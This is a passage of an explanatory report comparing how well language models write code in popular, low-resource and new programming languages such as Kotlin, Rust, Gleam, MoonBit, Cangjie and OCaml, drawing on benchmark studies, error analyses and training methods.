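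The model cards, the documents published with each model, show how much Python dominated. NVIDIA's *OpenCodeReasoning Nemotron 32B* recommends a prompt that tells the model to use only Python, and NVIDIA recommends the same wording for the OpenReasoning family. NVIDIA also has a variant aimed at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Its card, *OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B-IOI Overview*, lists 736,000 training examples in Python and 356,000 in C++, and lists no other language.

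Comparing NVIDIA's model with a related one in the Multi-LCB results gives some idea of what this training changed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which did not have NVIDIA's training, scored 27.5% in Python, 26.6% in Kotlin and 24.7% in Rust. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B scored about twice as high in Python (56.0%) but much lower in Kotlin (12.3%) and Rust (1.1%). The comparison is imperfect because NVIDIA didn't start from the Coder model, so part of the difference in Kotlin and Rust may have existed before the training.

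Two Qwen3 models from Alibaba each come in a version that reasons before it answers and a version that doesn't. The reasoning versions scored higher in every language, but the gains were uneven. At the smaller size, the gain was 25.1 points in Python but only 14.7 in Kotlin. At the larger size, it was 30.2 points in Python, 26.6 in Kotlin and 8.2 in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that developers train the reasoning ability itself mainly on Python.

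However, when GPT-OSS-120B moved from low to medium reasoning effort, its score rose by 15.1 points in Python and 15.2 in Kotlin. Extra reasoning can therefore help a model as much in Kotlin as in Python. The reason for the even gain is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published the mix of languages in the model's training data.

We can only infer that the leading laboratories train for the tested languages, but NVIDIA is documented to have trained its open models mainly on Python and judged them on a Python benchmark. The models it released were far weaker in other languages. They were specialized research models, though, and if a company sold a general coding assistant that failed 97% of Rust problems, customers would soon complain.

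NVIDIA's more recent training data still leans heavily toward Python. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a competitive-coding set with 1.9 million Python solutions, another 1.3 million Python solutions that use tools, and 1.0 million C++ solutions. GPT-OSS-120B generated all of them. It scored 71.0% in Kotlin and 70.5% in Rust, so it could have supplied solutions in other languages too.

### Missing skill or a failed format

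A model may fail a Kotlin problem because it doesn't know Kotlin well enough, because it has learned to answer in Python, or because its otherwise sound solution reads the input incorrectly. The difference matters to a buyer because better instructions or a harness with a compiler can easily fix some of these failures.

Ivanova and colleagues sorted the failures by type. The most common failure, for every model and in almost all languages, was a program that ran but printed the wrong output. Compilation errors, for example from missing imports or mismatched types, were much more common in compiled languages such as Rust, Go, Java and C++ than equivalent failures were in Python. Programs in Java, C# and Go also crashed more often, which the paper links to the extra code needed to read input. Empty answers were rare, and larger models almost never gave them.

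The large share of wrong answers doesn't explain the gaps between languages, because models give wrong answers in Python too. When a model scores lower in another language than in Python, the difference comes from additional failures, which the paper attributes to syntax and types for Rust and C++. The error categories don't include one for answers in the wrong language, so a Python program submitted as Kotlin would fail to compile and be grouped with a Kotlin program that has a missing import.

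Repeated attempts give a better indication of whether a model lacks the skill. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 17.3% of the Kotlin problems on an average attempt, but it solved 49.6% (65 of 131) at least once in ten attempts. It can therefore write working Kotlin for many problems that it usually fails. Either it often slips into Python, or it writes Kotlin with frequent small errors. Lack of skill is also part of the problem, since DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached 81.7% with ten attempts. In Rust, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B reached only 18.3% with ten attempts, and a change of format is unlikely to improve that much.

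Qwen3-235B-Thinking's Rust score rose from 47.7% with one attempt to 82.4% with ten, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 87.8%. Most of its deficit in Rust was therefore a lack of reliability. A harness that runs the compiler and returns the errors might recover much of that deficit, though Multi-LCB didn't test this.

Some low scores almost certainly come from the test format. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added, so a model that can solve a problem in TypeScript knows nearly all it needs to solve it in JavaScript. But the TypeScript programs ran in Deno and the JavaScript programs in Node.js, and programs read input differently in each. A team that uses the model for web pages would never have this problem with reading input.

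Old software may have lowered other scores. The paper's appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016, and Mono, an older system for running C#. Correct code that uses newer features of either language can fail to compile there. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66% and 72% in the ten other languages, but 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala. DeepSeek-R1-0528 showed no such dip, scoring 61.6% in C# and 62.3% in Scala, so old software alone can't explain GPT-OSS-120B's lower scores. Still, Scala may be easier for models than its last place suggests.

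### Contamination by language

Ivanova and colleagues found that the best models' scores fell from about 80% on LiveCodeBench problems from 2023 to about 60% on those from 2025, with sudden drops near the models' training cutoffs. They see this as evidence of contamination, but add that newer problems may also be harder.

Multi-LCB also claims that contamination differs by language. Its month-by-month results give little support for this, because scores decline in all twelve languages and the causes suggested in the appendix are general. Comparing scores on three sets of problems gives better evidence. The February to May 2025 set has the newest problems, and both of the longer sets include it.

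| Model and language | All 1,055 problems | July 2024 to May 2025 | February to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Python | 74.8% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Java | 68.2% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, Kotlin | 47.1% | 39.2% | 44.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Python | 80.2% | 69.8% | 64.4% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, Kotlin | 17.4% | 16.5% | 17.3% |

Qwen3-30B scored almost 20 points higher in Python on the full set than on the newest problems, but less than 3 points higher in Kotlin. If the older problems were simply easier, its Kotlin score should have gained more. Memorized solutions would produce this pattern, because people post many more contest solutions in Python and Java than in Kotlin. The gap between its Python and Kotlin scores therefore depends on which problems are used, at 28 points on the full set and 11 on the newest problems.

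Eight of the ten Qwen3 models scored higher in Kotlin on the newest problems than on the set that starts in July 2024. Memorization can't explain that rise, because the models are less likely to have seen the newest problems. The mix of problems may have changed, or the setup may have differed between runs. The comparison is consistent with contamination that varies by language but doesn't prove it.

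Some models may have seen even the newest problems in training. The paper gives 5 August 2025 as the approximate end of the training data for both GPT-OSS models, which is after the last problem in the test. OpenAI released the models that same day, so the true date must be earlier, but the paper doesn't show that it was before February. It gives no date for NVIDIA's models.

### Languages and models outside the test

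All of the tasks are contest problems, which are solved with short, self-contained programs written to a precise specification. Professional work in Kotlin often involves Android libraries, existing code and build tools, so a model could be good at one kind of task and poor at the other. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they tested no closed models. They planned to add GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but the newest models in the published results are the two GPT-OSS models from August 2025, which are more than a year older than the models in use in December 2026. Kotlin's website has a leaderboard of coding agents, updated on 20 November 2026, that includes results for recent closed models on resolving issues in Kotlin.

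The twelve languages are also all fairly popular. Ivanova and colleagues chose them partly from popularity rankings, and Kotlin, Scala and Rust come closest to being less common. The set doesn't include OCaml or Haskell, though Haskell is a planned addition and a related benchmark, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, uses some of the same problems in OCaml. Kotlin has about 40 times as many public repositories as OCaml, so the best models' small drop-offs in Kotlin may not carry over to languages with much less code to learn from.

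## From Python to Gleam: the same problems with ample, scarce and almost no training data

The least common languages in Multi-LCB are Kotlin, Scala and Rust, which all have plenty of public code. Giagnorio and colleagues included much less common languages. They gave models the same problems in two high-resource languages, five low-resource ones, and Gleam and MoonBit, in which the models had seen almost no code. Scores fell moderately in most of the low-resource languages and almost to zero on hard problems in Gleam and MoonBit.

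The study dates from June 2026, but its main comparison covers four older models: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba. The newest, Qwen 3, came out in April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models of December 2026 perform. The reasons for the failures, and the results of attempts to fix them, are more likely to still apply.

### Three parallel benchmarks

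Two of the three benchmarks are HumanEval and MBPP, which MultiPL-E already offered in the seven better-known languages. Giagnorio and colleagues added Gleam and MoonBit versions and kept only the problems available in all nine languages, 154 from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP. They built the third, McEval-Hard, from an existing benchmark with different problems for each of 40 languages. They collected its 385 hard problems, removed duplicates and problems that had no tests or depended on one language, and translated the remaining 227 into all nine.

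ChatGPT drafted the translations, and the researchers ran a syntax check on the drafts and then reviewed them by hand. Even the descriptions need careful wording, because a Python list corresponds to an Array in MoonBit, while a Python array corresponds to a FixedArray. The tests needed major repairs because ChatGPT didn't know the two languages. Louis Pilfold, the creator of Gleam, reviewed 50 of the Gleam problems and mostly suggested style changes. In a later check of 346 problems across the nine languages, the researchers found faults in 14 descriptions and two sets of tests. An error rate of about 4% is far too small to explain the gaps they measured.

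Each model answered every problem ten times. The prompt contained the problem description and the function's signature (its name, arguments and types), but no examples or documentation, and the model had no compiler.

### Scores in nine languages

Giagnorio and colleagues report average scores of 79% in the high-resource languages, 62% in the low-resource ones and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit. The 9% seems slightly too high, since the scores for those two languages in their results table average about 7%. The differences are clearest on McEval-Hard.

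| Language | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77.7% | 88.9% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Java | 59.3% | 86.4% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| R | 55.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% | 40.3% |
| Lua | 65.4% | 69.1% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| Haskell | 53.8% | 84.0% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| Julia | 52.4% | 73.2% | 48.4% | 44.8% |
| Racket | 32.3% | 52.1% | 33.0% | 28.2% |
| Gleam | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
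| MoonBit | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The Python ranking held up fairly well in the five low-resource languages. The best model in Python, o3-mini, was also the best in all five, and Qwen 3 was last in all five. But the gaps between models changed a lot. GPT-4o led Qwen 2.5 Coder by 7 points in Python and 22 in Haskell, but the two were level in Racket. A Haskell team with only the Python scores would have picked the best model but badly underestimated how much worse a cheaper one would do.

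The Python scores also gave little indication of how the models would compare in Gleam. GPT-4o and o3-mini solved 84.9% and 84.3% of the problems in the Python version of MBPP. In Gleam, GPT-4o solved 20.3% of the same problems and o3-mini solved 7.8%.

*Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, has an even sharper example. It tested six older models on HumanEval problems. In Python, the very small model DeepSeek Coder 1B scored 61.3% and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot scored 61.7%. In Julia, DeepSeek Coder scored 19.2% and Copilot 53.5%. In Racket, DeepSeek Coder scored 7.0% and Copilot 24.7%.

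The size of the drop also varied between the four newer models. On McEval-Hard, o3-mini scored on average 17 points lower in the five low-resource languages than in Python, compared with 26 points lower for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 Coder and 31 for Qwen 3. In Haskell, o3-mini lost only 5 points. It is a reasoning model, and being able to work through an unfamiliar construct before answering may have helped.

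Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however. Qwen 3 32B is also a reasoning model and had the largest drop, and o3-mini still lost 37 points in Racket. Multi-LCB's results were similarly mixed. A model's training data probably matters at least as much.

### Why Lua beats R

R has almost twice as many public repositories as Lua, yet the models scored higher in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons (four models on three benchmarks). The exception was o3-mini on McEval-Hard. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. A model that writes Python well can apply much of what it learned to a language with similar loops, functions and data structures.

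A simpler explanation, also consistent with their figures, is that R may have no more useful code than Lua. A raw count of repositories includes homework and abandoned experiments, which add little to the training data. If we count only repositories with at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show approval, R has about 18,000 and Lua about 19,000.

Julia's scores are harder to explain this way. In the 2025 study, Julia had 6,000 repositories with at least ten stars and R had 16,000, but all six models did better in Julia, averaging 36.5% compared with 23.1% in R. The researchers note that Julia repositories may be larger, and that people use R mainly for statistics, while HumanEval consists of general exercises with lists, numbers and text.

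One of their examples shows how that mismatch can produce a failure. The task is to write a function that takes a list of strings and returns those containing a given substring. DeepSeek Coder 33B solved it in Python and Lua. Its R program returned a vector, the usual R container for a series of values, when the tests required a list. It also returned a null value instead of an empty list when nothing matched. Returning null is a real bug, but many R programmers would consider a vector the natural choice. Low R scores may therefore partly reflect how poorly Python exercises suit R.

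Knowledge from similar languages can also mislead a model. Some of the failed Julia programs in that study called `push`, a function in many popular languages, but the Julia function is `push!`.

### Syntax errors and wrong answers

To find out why the models failed, Giagnorio and colleagues separated syntactic from semantic failures. A program fails syntactically if it breaks the language's grammar, so the compiler can't parse it. It fails semantically if its grammar is valid but it crashes or fails a test.

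Syntax errors accounted for fewer than 10% of failures in most of the high- and low-resource languages, but for the great majority in Gleam and MoonBit. The share was about two thirds for GPT-4o, the best model in these two languages, and reached 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. Java was an exception among the popular languages, at about 30%, which the researchers attribute to the class declarations, types and modifiers that even a short Java program needs. Java programs failed much less often overall, so the number of syntax errors was still small.

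A model that solves a problem in Haskell has found an algorithm that usually works in Gleam too. The error analysis suggests that the models often failed in Gleam because they couldn't express the algorithm in valid code. It doesn't show that the algorithms were right, though, because a program that doesn't parse can't be tested for other mistakes.

Easy problems can hide a model's weakness in a language because the answer looks the same in many languages. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a cube with side `l`. The prompt already contains the MoonBit signature, so the model only has to write `return l * l * l`, which also works in Java. GPT-4o solved 17% of the MBPP problems in MoonBit and 20% in Gleam, but about 1% of the hard problems in either language. In Python, its score fell only from 85% to 78%. A team that tests a model on a few simple functions could therefore greatly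 overestimate how well it writes code in the team's language.

### Help in the prompt

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models Gleam and MoonBit. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B is the only model on which they tried every method. The table shows its scores on McEval-Hard.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
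| A manual written for these problems | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training of the base model | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus the weight difference | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The first three methods only change the prompt. For the examples, software picked the five functions most similar to the problem from a collection of public code. For the retrieved documentation, another model planned a solution, wrote a search query for each step, such as "How to sort a list?", and summarized the results. Across the four models, the examples reduced syntax errors by 15% and the documentation by 9%, so code seems to help models with syntax somewhat more than descriptions of code do.

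The manual tested how much prompting could help. It covered every feature needed for the benchmark problems, whereas a company wouldn't know in advance which features it would need. On HumanEval, the manual raised the model's score from 6.5% to 15.6% in Gleam and from 11.0% to 32.5% in MoonBit, but it made little difference on the hard problems in Gleam.

A short syntax guide helped larger models far more in Cangjie, a language that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CangjieBench, by translating 248 Python problems by hand. Of these, 164 come from HumanEval and ask for a function, and the other 84 ask for a class, which groups related functions and data. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's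 Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

With only the problem description, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the problems and Kimi-K2 15.3%. Cheng and colleagues then added a guide to Cangjie's syntax to every prompt. The guide was 2,146 tokens (words or parts of words) long, or a few pages of text. GPT-5's score rose to 50.4% and Kimi-K2's to 40.7%, reversing their order. The score without the guide mostly measured how much Cangjie each model already knew. The score with the guide also measured how well the model could apply a description of a new language, so it is probably more useful to a team that can write such a guide.

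The guide worked better than retrieval for every model in the study. GPT-5 scored 26.2% with retrieved documentation and 33.9% with retrieved code. In one case, the problem required splitting a string, but the search returned documentation about lists, and the model called a function that Cangjie doesn't have.

These gains are much larger than those in Gleam, partly because the problems are easier than McEval-Hard. The models are also larger, as Cheng and colleagues left out those with fewer than 200 billion parameters after they scored close to zero in pilot runs. Even with the guide, GPT-5 solved only 23.8% of the class problems, compared with 64.0% of the function problems.

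The failures confirm that syntax errors had hidden other gaps in the models' knowledge of Cangjie. Without the guide, 84% of the failed programs contained syntax borrowed from another language, such as an `if` condition without the parentheses that Cangjie requires. With it, the share fell to 30%. But failures from calling nonexistent library functions, or calling real ones incorrectly, rose from about 175 to about 327 across the six models.

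Cheng and colleagues also gave the models a correct Python solution to translate. With the guide in the prompt, this lowered GPT-5's score on the function problems from 64.0% to 44.5%. Its compile rate fell by a similar amount, so the Python code seems to have led it to use more Python syntax. When GPT-5 worked in a harness that let it read the documentation, compile its code and revise it, a Python solution instead raised its overall score from 66.9% to 77.0%.

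The harness gave the best single-attempt results, but GPT-5 used about 392,000 tokens per function problem with it. Ten separate attempts with the syntax guide used about 46,000 tokens and produced at least one correct program for 96.3% of the problems, compared with 84.8% for the harness. A team can benefit from repeated attempts only if it has tests that identify the correct program. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, did better with the guide alone, scoring 33.9% compared with about 20% in either of two harnesses.

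### Changing the training data

An older experiment gives more direct evidence that the mix of languages in the training data causes part of the gap. In *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*, Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch on code in 14 languages. Some models received the languages in their natural proportions, while others received a more balanced mix, with less code from the common languages and files from the rare ones repeated up to a fixed number of times. The researchers compared the models using BabelCode, their software for running a benchmark in many languages.

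Balancing the data raised scores by an average of 66% in the seven less common languages, which included Haskell, Julia, Lua and R, and lowered them by 13% in the seven most common ones. These are relative changes, so a 66% gain takes a score from 10% to 16.6%. On HumanEval, the average gain in the less common languages was 112% for models with one billion parameters but only 19% for those with four billion. The loss in the common languages also shrank, from 15% to 9%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend is some reason to expect both effects to be smaller in large ones.

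A company that uses an existing model can't change its original training data, but if the weights are public it can train the model further. The 2025 study found that this can lower a model's scores. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on examples of the task) with about 40,000 functions in R or Racket. In Racket, DeepSeek Coder 1B improved from 7.0% to 18.1%, but the 33B version fell from 32.5% to 28.0%. In R, the 33B version's score fell from 30.2% to 25.3%, while two examples in the prompt raised it to 38.3%.

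In Gleam and MoonBit, fine-tuning helped the 32B models, as the table shows for Qwen 2.5 Coder. The results probably differ because the larger DeepSeek model could already write some R and Racket, and training on a narrow set of functions disrupted that ability. The Qwen models could write almost no Gleam before fine-tuning, so there was little ability to disrupt.

Fine-tuning for this task requires pairs of a function and its description, which are scarce in a new language. Giagnorio and colleagues found 3.6 million tokens of these pairs in Gleam and 0.5 million in MoonBit. Further pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, can use whole files and documentation. They collected 28.3 million tokens for it in Gleam and 13.7 million in MoonBit, and got much better results.

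The drawback is that further pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Developers usually build a base model that continues text and then train it to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Giagnorio and colleagues pre-trained the base model on the new language and then restored the missing ability by arithmetic on the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

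new model = base model trained on Gleam + (instruction-tuned model − original base model)

The part in brackets is the weight difference, which captures what instruction training changed. The method requires three models of the same size and design, but the calculation takes so little computing power that it doesn't need specialized chips. The method raised Qwen 2.5 Coder's score on the hard Gleam problems from 12.5% to 26.1%. The MoonBit score of 32.6% almost equals the 33.0% that the ordinary version of the model scored in Racket, although the researchers had only 3,609 files of MoonBit code.

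The training method mattered more than model size. Qwen 3 8B reached 22.3% on the hard Gleam problems with the weight difference, while the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B reached 3.9%. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* likewise reports that specialized models beat general-purpose ones at code completion in the language Pharo. Outsiders can't use these methods on closed models because the weights are not available.

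### Compilers and newer models

The models in the 2026 Gleam tests couldn't run a compiler, although most of their failures were errors a compiler would have reported. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025), a workshop paper on Microsoft's research site, compared four ways of helping models, including retrieval and tool calling, which lets a model use other software. Tool calling helped more in low-resource than in high-resource languages. A likely reason is that a compiler or similar tool supplies facts about the language that the model didn't learn in training.

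A second Cangjie benchmark, the similarly named Cangjie-bench, supports this. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models searchable documentation and a way to run code. On 155 function problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 3.2% to 63.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 45.2% to 81.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 42 points to 19. A third model, Qwen3-Max, scored 73.6% with both tools and 53.6% with only one of them, whichever one it was.

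Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 45.2% without help also shows how quickly a language can stop being a no-resource one. In the other Cangjie study, which used HumanEval problems too, GPT-5 solved 6.7% without help. The translations and settings differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Claude had learned considerably more Cangjie.

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more than a year newer than GPT-4o on MoonBit. The agents had to build 22 complete programs, such as a decoder for ZIP files, from official specifications. Each program needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The agents could compile their code, run a tenth of the tests and submit repeatedly until they passed the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the programs and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15.

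The newest model in the earlier study, less than a year older than these agents, solved under 1% of the hard MoonBit functions. The comparison doesn't show how much the models themselves improved, because the agents had a compiler, tests and many attempts, and their training data may have contained more MoonBit. Zhang and colleagues tested no other language, so their results don't show how much better the agents would have done in Python. Several members of the team also work on MoonBit, so they have an interest in showing that agents can use it.

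Claude Opus 4.6 completed all six of the easiest programs, Kimi K2.5 completed two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none. Yet Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, the Python benchmark (79.6% and 76.8%).

Less evidence has been published on how current agents perform in Gleam. In *AI Agents Love Gleam*, Dave Rapin describes using coding agents to build a new version of his company's product, Curling IO, in Gleam. He accepts that agents don't write Gleam better than other languages, since they have less of it to learn from, but finds that the compiler's messages let them correct their mistakes without waiting for a person. This is one developer's experience and includes no measurements, though it is consistent with the Cangjie results.

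Recent agents differ most in languages that nobody uses for real work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six agents in four esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes. A Brainfuck program, for example, consists of single symbols that move a pointer and change numbers in memory. Each agent attempted 80 short problems in each language and could run its programs before submitting them.

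Average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting. The same six agents are only 6.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. On LiveCodeBench, Kimi K2.5 scores 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scores 84.1%. Part of the difference may come from the harnesses, since each company's models ran in a different one. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept about the same scores in two of the languages when they ran in the harness that Kimi used.

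The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, which let them use named variables and reusable functions. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Generating code this way would be of little use to a Gleam team, which needs code that its programmers can read and maintain. The ability to run code was just as important. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) used the same problems with simpler prompting methods, and its best result was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. As a full agent, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in that language.

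Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strong agents' method on to weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice. With a small library of working Python helper functions, it solved 64, as many as Opus 4.6 had solved. The same library raised Claude Haiku 4.5's total only from four to seven.

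## OCaml: university assignments and contest problems

Published OCaml scores for 2025 models range from almost 0% to 96%. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 2% on one test and 95% on another. An OCaml score therefore means little unless the reader knows the task, how it was graded and how much reasoning the model did.

OCaml is a functional language, first released in 1996, that programmers use to write compilers, proof-checking software and financial systems. It has fewer public repositories than Kotlin and more than Gleam. The function below averages a list of test scores and returns `None` if the list is empty.

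```ocaml
let average scores =
  let rec go total count = function
    | [] -> if count = 0 then None
            else Some (total /. float_of_int count)
    | x :: rest -> go (total +. x) (count + 1) rest
  in
  go 0.0 0 scores
```

The code declares no types. The compiler works them out from how the program uses each value, which is called type inference. Here it infers that `scores` is a list of decimals because the code adds them with `+.`, OCaml's operator for decimal numbers. It would reject `total + x` because `+` adds whole numbers. The two lines that start with a bar use pattern matching. One handles an empty list, and the other splits a list into its first element, `x`, and the rest. The function `go` is tail-recursive, which means that it calls itself only as its last step, so it can process a long list without keeping unfinished additions in memory.

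Models often get details of OCaml wrong. *Three steps for OCaml to crest the AI humps* (Jaffer, Ludlam and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual mistakes: leaving out `rec`, mixing integer and floating-point operators, forgetting parentheses around a nested `match`, and calling functions that don't exist, such as `List.sub`. The compiler would catch most of these, but models couldn't use it in most of the published OCaml tests.

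### The McGill assignments

The most detailed OCaml study, *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026), uses material from a second-year course at McGill University. It tested nine models on three benchmarks. The study came out in February 2026, but its newest models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, date from early 2025.

The first benchmark consists of ten homework assignments with 53 tasks in total. The second has 150 faulty programs that students wrote in 2022, divided equally among syntax errors, type errors and logical errors. The third has 50 conceptual questions from exams and exam preparation, on topics such as variable scope and proofs by induction. Each model answered every prompt five times. Each homework prompt contained a whole assignment of two to thirteen tasks.

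To earn the top grade, "Mastery", code had to pass the tests and a manual check by two teaching assistants, who looked at whether it used the method the assignment asked for and included only what was required. The lower grades were Proficient, Developing and Beginning, and code that didn't compile was non-gradable. A correct answer lost marks if it wasn't tail-recursive when the task demanded it, used a forbidden library function, or was inefficient. Manual checks like these catch failures that tests miss. For example, GPT-4o used higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as arguments) in an assignment that ruled them out, and o3-mini wrote its own helper functions in an assignment that required higher-order functions.

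| Model | Homework: Mastery | Homework: non-gradable | Syntax repair: Mastery | Type repair: Mastery | Logic repair: Mastery | Concepts: Mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% | 81.2% | 75.6% | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 27.9% | 62.0% | 55.6% | 48.8% | 44.4% |
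| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% | 30.9% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 40.8% | 42.6% | 43.6% | 37.6% | 33.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 28.3% | 67.2% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 50.9% | 47.6% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 67.9% | 42.4% | 40.8% | 37.6% | 16.8% |

The top three models are too close to rank on homework. Each model answered 53 tasks five times, and o3-mini got ten more of its 265 answers right than GPT-4o, a lead of about 4 points. The standard error is about 6 points if a model's five answers to a task tend to be all right or all wrong. The weakest four models all scored below 41%, and their gap to the top three is far too large to be due to chance.

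Small models did much better at repairing code than at writing it. Llama 3.1 8B reached Mastery on 16% of the homework answers but 42% of the syntax repairs. The repair tasks were easier because each involved a single function and, for syntax and type errors, the prompt included the compiler's message. Even so, the best models fixed about four in five syntax and type errors in one attempt, which suggests that models in a harness with a compiler could fix many of their answers that failed to compile.

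Zhang and colleagues also divided the homework by difficulty. The best models reached Mastery on more than 60% of both the basic tasks, such as simple recursion, and the advanced ones, such as lazy evaluation (computing values only when they are needed). On programming language theory, where students extend a type checker and an interpreter for a small language, Mastery rates were a third to a half of those on basic tasks. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had no Mastery answers on the theory tasks.

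The theory result is weak evidence about OCaml itself. It comes from six tasks in two assignments, which also have by far the longest prompts, at about 2,700 and 3,600 tokens compared with at most 1,400 for the others. A type checker would probably be hard to write in Python too. The results were similar on the conceptual questions, which involve no code to compile. Most models did about half as well on the advanced questions as on the basic ones.

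For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran BURST, an OCaml synthesis tool that searches for a program matching a precise specification. It solved six of the 53 tasks (11.3%), mostly tree traversals. BURST was built for small recursive functions, so its low score mainly reflects the wider range of the homework.

### The comparison with Python and Java

According to the study's abstract, the top models solve far fewer homework problems in OCaml than introductory problems in Python and Java. The paper compares their Mastery rates of about 70% on the OCaml homework with top models' scores above 90% on HumanEval and MBPP, but says that strict conclusions across languages are impossible.

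Unlike HumanEval and MBPP, the homework requires several functions at once, some of which use techniques that most Python programmers never need. One type error stops a whole OCaml file from compiling, so a model may also have failed several tasks because of a single error.

The difference in grading could explain the entire gap. Code must compile to pass every test, and 8.7% of o3-mini's answers were non-gradable. Its score under the usual all-tests rule is therefore between 74%, if every answer below Mastery failed a test, and 91%, if the gradable ones lost marks only for method or style. In the experiments by Giagnorio and colleagues, o3-mini solved 84% of the MBPP problems in Python. The McGill results are thus compatible with a drop-off of ten points or with none.

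In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate by testing models on the same 721 LeetCode problems in OCaml, Haskell, Scala and Java. LeetCode doesn't support OCaml or Haskell, so they wrote software to convert its Python starter code into both languages. Each model had one attempt, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning turned off.

| Model | Java: solved | OCaml: solved | Java: compile errors | OCaml: compile errors |
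|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.2% | 9.4% | 10.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 36.2% | 6.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 52.2% | 4.6% | 13.7% |

GPT-5's solve rate was 9 percentage points lower in OCaml than in Java, a gap about half as large as the one for Haskell. Compilation failures were 9 points more common in OCaml and wrong answers were 6 points more common, but timeouts were 6 points less common. Java programs timed out about 7% to 10% of the time for all three models. OCaml isn't much faster than Java, so the Java test setup may have caused some of these timeouts, and the true gap could be larger. Contamination may instead exaggerate the gap, because people can submit Java solutions to LeetCode but not OCaml ones.

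### Correct code that an OCaml programmer might reject

Lang and colleagues also assessed code quality, using automatic tools in place of teaching assistants. They called a program clean if the standard OCaml build and formatting tools reported no problems. Among the OCaml solutions that passed the tests, 61% of GPT-4o's and 44% of GPT-5's were clean. A keyword search found imperative patterns, such as variables that the program overwrites, in 42% of GPT-4o's OCaml programs and 80% of GPT-5's. Such patterns are normal in Python or Java, but functional programmers try to avoid them.

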